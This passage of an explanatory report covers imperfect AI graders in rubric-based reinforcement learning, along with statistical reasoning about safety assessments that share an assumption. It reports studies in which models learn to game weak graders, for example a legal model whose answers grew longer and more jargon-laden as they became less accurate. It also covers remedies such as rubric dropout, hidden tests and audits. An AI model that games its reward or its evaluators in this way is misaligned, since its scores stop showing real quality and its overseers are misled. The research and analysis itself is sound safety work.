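These faults were artificial, but AI graders have similar ones. Graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. They checked the results against a panel of three leading models. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92% in both subjects.

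At regular intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly counted as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The strong grader also couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who ignored the rubric preferred the model's answers from before it was trained with this grader. After training, its answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

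In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that scores from a training grader and a stronger judge diverged during training. On medical questions, the training grader's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps into training and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The opposite movement of the two scores suggests that the model was exploiting the grader, since a judge that was merely stricter would give lower scores throughout.

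Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had described the same pattern in 2023 for reward models trained on people's ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that the gap between the reward model's score and actual quality grew predictably with more optimisation. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the gap's growth, but by less each time. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites later work showing that an imperfect score can also lead to steady improvement instead of decline.

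*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose answers came to look more professional as they became less accurate. The model learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and it improved on only four.

The experiment closest to training an automated researcher had a better outcome. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write research plans. An AI took research goals and grading criteria from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original model graded the new plans against those criteria. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time.

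Training with a quite fallible grader can therefore still teach a model something useful about research. But the experts judged the plans without carrying them out, and they thought the new plans were less feasible and slightly less clear. It also mattered when training stopped. After about 120 steps, the training grader's scores kept rising but started to diverge from those of a stronger model, and the developers chose the version from step 100. Goel and colleagues point out that a company training the most capable model has no stronger model for comparison, so it would need human experts to detect this divergence.

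The same comparison shows why agreement on individual items can be misleading. A jury of three AI models agreed with the experts' preferences with a kappa of only 0.297, yet it also found that the trained model was better overall. Random grading errors on individual plans tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that the trained model had learned to cause would not.

One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. These figures don't establish a minimum accuracy for safe training, because accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor measure of how well a grader catches rare flaws, and it can change as the model does. In another study, a grader caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a grader's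 errors on the model's own answers, at both the start and the end of training.

Some remedies help, but only partly. Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was rewarded every time. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge then fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct grader for one step in ten largely eliminated the early stalling. Preventing collapse required a correct grader at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick.

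### When ten papers agree

A decision about a whole system rests on many findings, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that those findings may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten papers each assess whether a system is safe. Each paper has an 80% chance of concluding that the system is safe if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Before reading them, the developer thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

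A "safe" verdict is twice as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, so it doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the papers' errors are independent, ten such verdicts multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The probability that the system is safe is then 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, every paper's verdict will be "safe" whatever the system is like. After *n* papers with the verdict "safe" and none with "unsafe", the probability that the system is safe is

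$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8^n}{(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8^n) + (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4^n)}$$

| Papers, all with the verdict "safe" | Probability of safety if errors are independent | Probability of safety with the shared assumption | Probability that the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 62% | 29% |
| 3 | 89% | 71% | 46% |
| 5 | 97% | 69% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 59% | 82% |

The first few "safe" verdicts are reassuring because an unsafe system would probably have failed at least one of the tests. After three, more verdicts add little reassurance, since an unsafe system would pass three working tests only 6% of the time. Further agreement mainly makes the assumption more doubtful. If the papers' methods worked, even a safe system would get ten "safe" verdicts out of ten only 11% of the time. A false assumption would produce ten every time, so it becomes the likelier explanation.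 In that case the papers provide no evidence about the system, and the probability that it is safe falls back towards the original 50%.

Some disagreement would be more reassuring. If eight verdicts were "safe" and two "unsafe", the developer would know the assumption was true, because a false assumption would have made all ten "safe". The probability of safety would then be about 97%.

The numbers are invented, and the fall in probability after three papers depends on a false assumption making all the papers agree. If the false assumption instead gave each paper an 80% chance of a "safe" verdict, whether or not the system was safe, the probability would keep rising, but only to about 83%. In both versions, more papers of the same kind can't overcome the doubt about the assumption they share.

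One more "safe" verdict, from a paper that is as accurate as the others but doesn't rely on the assumption, would raise the probability from 59% to 74%. The developer could also apply the ten papers' methods to a model that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. If all ten verdicts were still "safe", something would be wrong with the methods. If some were "unsafe", that would be encouraging, though the methods might still fail on the real system.

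### What each use requires

No single remedy deals with all of these errors:

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Average more graders | Individual inconsistency | Anything the graders get wrong together |
| Test the winner on hidden questions | Luck, and tricks that work only on the original test | Flaws that both tests share |
| Use varied graders or criteria | Mistakes peculiar to one grader or criterion | Mistakes common to all of them |
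| Have experts closely audit a random sample | Mistakes that routine grading misses, including good work it rejects | Mistakes the auditors can't recognise |

A rough grade is enough for choosing what to read. Suppose an editor has time to read ten papers out of 100. If reviewers' shared judgement tracks quality, the ten papers that a single reviewer scores highest will be about 1.0 standard deviations better than average. Three reviewers would raise this to about 1.4, and a perfect grader would reach about 1.8. Mistakes mostly waste time, unless every grader undervalues the same unfamiliar approach. Reading a few low-scoring papers chosen at random would show whether that is happening.

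A grader used for training has to reward real improvements more than imitations of them. It can score all work too generously and make a fair number of random mistakes, but even a rare error is dangerous if the model can learn to cause it. Hidden tests and random audits are most useful if developers repeat them as the model changes, and stop training when the training score rises without a matching improvement on other measures. Developers also have to keep the auditors' verdicts out of the training rewards, or the model may learn to satisfy the auditors too.

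Grading must be much more accurate when people will rely on the result and a mistake can't be undone. Suppose a developer plans to deploy ten successive systems and wants the total risk of deploying an unsafe one to stay below 1%. Each approved system can then have only about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. If one candidate in ten is unsafe and the assessment approves every safe one, it can approve no more than about 0.9% of the unsafe ones.

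Proving that an assessment is this accurate would take an impractical number of tests. To be 95% confident that the rate of wrong approvals was below 0.9%, the developer would have to try the assessment on about 330 unsafe systems, and it would have to reject every one. Random audits also need large samples. Finding no serious errors in 60 papers shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 papers, again with no serious errors.

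Researchers could build hundreds of small unsafe models, but these may not resemble the system the developer wants to deploy, so a grader's good track record on them can't establish the accuracy required for the final decision. The developer would need lines of evidence that don't share an assumption, or a way to make mistakes less harmful. Limiting what a new system can do at first and keeping the ability to withdraw it lowers the accuracy needed for each decision, as long as people would notice a failure in time.
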